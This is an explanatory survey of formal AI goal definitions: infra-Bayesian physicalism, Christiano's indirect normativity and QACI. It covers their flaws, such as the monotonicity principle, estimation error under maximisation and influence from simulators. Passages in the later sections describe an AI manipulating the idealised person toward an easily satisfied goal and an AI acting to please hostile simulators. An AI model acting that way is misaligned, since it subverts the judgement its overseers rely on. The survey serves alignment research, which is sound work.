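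In this theory, a hypothesis can't specify a calculation's result with certainty unless something in the universe carries out the calculation. It must allow both values for a digit that nobody ever computes. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by its worst case, so an agent whose loss depended on the 10^100th digit itself would act as if the digit had the worse value.

An agent can still learn something about the result, because a rough calculation can narrow it down. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts this as an advantage when the full calculation is a detailed simulation of a person. The agent can use rules of thumb to predict whether someone would suffer, without running a simulation so exact that it would itself be a suffering person. But this caution could also prevent the agent from learning what it needs to know, so its designers may have to let it take some risk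 of creating such a person.

The original theory had a more serious problem, the *monotonicity principle*. Under this principle, the agent's loss cannot rise if the universe runs more calculations and the results stay the same. Suppose one calculation amounts to a happy life and another to a miserable one. Most people would say that a universe with only the miserable life is worse than an empty one. An agent that obeys the principle cannot agree, and it must also regard a universe with both lives as at least as good as one with only the happy life.

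The principle comes from the theory's original method for working out which calculations are running, the *liberal bridge transform*, which never rules out that the universe runs every calculation. If the loss were 1 whenever the miserable life runs, the agent's worst-case loss would be 1 whatever it did, and it would have no reason to prevent that life. The possibility that extra calculations are running is harmless only if running more calculations never increases the loss.

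About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. The 2025 version replaces the earlier method with a *conservative bridge transform*, which starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few calculations as the evidence allows. This lets the agent believe that a calculation is not running and prefer that it not run.

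The new method has its own oddity, because narrowing down what the agent believes about physics and mathematics can add possibilities when it should only remove them. An agent that starts with no information is confident that physics and calculations are unrelated, and it may have to abandon this view when it learns something.

### How good the guesses have to be

Each of these goals is useful only if a capable agent can estimate it well enough to act on it. Leake argues that people already make such estimates. Someone can guess what a friend is thinking about, even though calculating it from first principles would mean simulating the universe from its beginning. An AI cleverer than people should guess at least as well, and if it can't, it can ask them. A confined AI that halts after a single action can't ask anyone, so it has to rely on what is in its files, at least until it has built a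 successor.

The argument is convincing for simple judgements. An AI that has read Wikipedia should be able to work out that someone told to score actions well would not give a high score to killing everyone. The argument is much less convincing for the result of a thousand years of thought, because nobody has seen an example.

Maximising an estimate also makes its errors more important. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 equally good actions, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest estimate will look about 0.32 better than it is. With a million actions, the figure is about 0.49. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* similarly objects that maximising a good approximation of the right utility function may lead to very different results from maximising the function itself.

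An agent that knew how large its errors were could allow for them by trusting its most extreme estimates less. But it can only learn how large they are by comparing some of its estimates with the truth, and it will never get feedback about U or S(a). It could practise by predicting what real people answer after a day of thought, but this would test only the first query in the chain and not the next 365,000.

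Christiano came to share some of these doubts. An AI might be able to gain power in the world without being able to reason about the 2012 definition. The virtual person also lives in conditions unlike anyone's, and might reach conclusions that real people would reject. A later version therefore defines utility through people who could actually exist. Someone today hands the judgement to a person slightly in the future, whom their AI has protected in the meantime. That person does the same, and so on. The AI only needs to predict the future and to predict ordinary people, which it would have to be good at anyway.

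A reader objected that the chain might pass through very unlikely futures, which an AI can predict badly with little consequence. Christiano wanted to choose people as similar as possible to those who will actually live in the world the AI brings about. But he also acknowledged that people at the end of the chain may realise that something went wrong in their past and not want to report it, because the AI would then choose a different future and they would never exist.

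### Picking out the wrong object

A precise definition can still specify the wrong thing. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes one way this could happen. If the universe follows simple rules, the shortest program that reproduces a person's data may be one that simulates the whole universe and then locates the person in it. Such a program does not isolate the person, so it is unclear what would happen if someone connected it to an imaginary environment.

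QACI is less exposed to this problem because it tries to find the person inside a universe. Orthogonal also argues that files are easier to define than physical things. In reply to a comment on its plan, Orthogonal wrote that an AI whose goal is to make diamonds would be harder to design than one with a good goal, because the designer would have to define a diamond in terms that still apply after any change in physics. A file is just a string of bits. But QACI still has to favour the right string of bits in the right universe, and nobody can check which one it favours, because that would require running the search.

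A model that finds the right person can still leave out something important. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out of the model. But people who have never been hungry may not understand why suffering matters. Every such choice, along with the length of the simulation, could affect what the person decides after centuries.

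Christiano has a partial reply. Small errors in a model of a brain quickly lead to wrong predictions, so bad models are easier to rule out by comparing them with the real person's behaviour. The person also doesn't have to work out a complete theory of value. They could conclude that the AI should do what people want and ask them when the time comes, and many slightly different versions of the person might reach that conclusion.

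If nearly all careful thinkers would reach the same conclusions, different versions of the model would agree, and its details would hardly matter. *On the limits of idealized values* gives reasons to doubt that thinkers would converge in this way. Different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and choosing between them already requires a view about which is best. A person can decide to treat one of these processes as an authority, but the essay expresses doubt that any of them is uniquely correct.

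### Influence from inside the calculation

The calculation may contain agents with their own aims. *Hazards for formal specifications* considers a powerful civilisation that simulates the person whose behaviour the definition refers to. If the simulated person fits the data as well as the real one, the simulators can influence the result by changing the simulated person's surroundings. An AI that expects this would try to please the simulators.

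Leake and Persson try to reduce this risk by choosing the matching world-states that are closest in time, so that a copy of the question made much later by someone else should not count. They also considered tying the definition more closely to the AI's own actions, but were not sure this would help much.

In the discussion of QACI, a commenter supposed that hypotheses in which hostile agents control the answer have 5% of the weight. Averaging over all hypotheses would let those agents influence every decision, so the commenter suggested following one hypothesis picked at random, which would be safe 95% of the time. Averaging still seems safer, as long as disasters score well below everything else in the honest answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the hostile hypotheses can change the difference between two actions by at most 0.05. They can reverse the AI's choice only if the other hypotheses'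 average scores for the two actions are within about 0.053 of each other. With a random pick, the hostile agents would have a 5% chance of choosing the action outright.

Hostile agents might also make threats. *An argument against indirect normativity* claims that there is an argument involving blackmail against Christiano's approach, and reports that Christiano agreed the argument was serious. The post withholds the details, so the argument is hard to assess. One reply was that blackmail could threaten any AI that considers what other agents would do, whatever its goal. Another was that the people inside the calculation could also notice the danger, and refuse to bargain until they knew how to do so safely. Leake and Persson mention a bargaining rule by Diffractor that might replace the average and make threats less effective.

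The AI could also influence the virtual person's choice. If the person thinks about what the AI will do, the AI may have a reason to act in ways that lead the person to choose an easily satisfied goal. The remedy suggested in the discussion of Christiano's definition was to give the calculation no input and keep the AI out of it until the people inside understood how to include it safely. Leake's design also ignores all input, so the correct scores are fixed before the AI starts.

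Infra-Bayesian physicalism approaches the problem through the agent's beliefs. If an agent describes the world in terms of its own observations, a hypothesis in which the world depends on those observations can be simple, for example that a constant of nature will double if the agent's camera shows a single colour. Some hypotheses about simulators become more probable in a similar way. A physicalist agent has to describe its camera in terms of the laws of physics, which makes such hypotheses complicated and therefore unlikely. It could still believe in simulators if it had evidence for them.

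### Specifying the decision rule

If U gives a value to each world, an agent still can't choose an action without probabilities for worlds and a way to work out what would happen if it took that action. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano proposes leaving this to the idealised person too. The goal is then defined by how good the person would judge an *action* to be after long reflection, rather than by how good a world would be. The person can decide which decision theory to use, and the AI only has to estimate their judgement.

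QACI adopts the same idea by asking the idealised person to score actions. The person must then understand what each action would lead to, but Christiano does not consider this very demanding. The person need only be as wise as the AI, because a consequence the AI cannot foresee will not affect its choice.

Christiano was less sure that a real AI would fit this description. A very capable system may not consider actions one at a time and pick the best. It also has to decide what to think about, and its designers may need a theory of choice to understand how its parts work together. The AI must handle its logical uncertainty about the verdict before the idealised person can advise it how.

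The commenter who suggested picking a hypothesis at random also noted a problem with letting QACI's answers contain further queries. Suppose a query must return 0 or 1, and the person always answers "the opposite of whatever this query returns". Neither value is consistent with that answer. Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language of this kind cannot completely define its own truths, so some restriction is necessary. The commenter suggested a hierarchy in which each query can refer only to queries at lower levels. Leake and Persson discard answers that do not evaluate properly. This resolves the example if the definition can specify which answers those are.

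### The state of the three programmes

Christiano has replaced the 2012 definition with the later one about people who could really exist. The later definition was meant mainly to clarify which questions an AI would have to answer honestly for such a plan to work.

Leake and Persson believe their formalisation has most of the critical details of QACI, but some essential parts are missing. They list the properties the signature must have without supplying a function that has them, and they have not settled how to combine the scores. Leake has considered a simpler version that would identify the person as whoever is using the AI's computer, without a random file. Designing an AI that could pursue the goal is a separate, unsolved problem. Orthogonal expected the plan to prevent a catastrophe in at most half of possible futures, and perhaps in less than a tenth.

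Work on infra-Bayesian physicalism was still under way in 2025. According to ALTER (2025), a research organisation in Israel, Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation with additional support. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap now that agents no longer have to obey the monotonicity principle. Nobody has proved a limit on how much a physicalist agent would lose while it learns, or settled how to define that loss. Kosoy has suggested starting with what an agent can learn about mathematics, because a single mistake in the physical world may be irreversible. An agent with enough computing power could learn about calculations by running them, if running them has no side effects.
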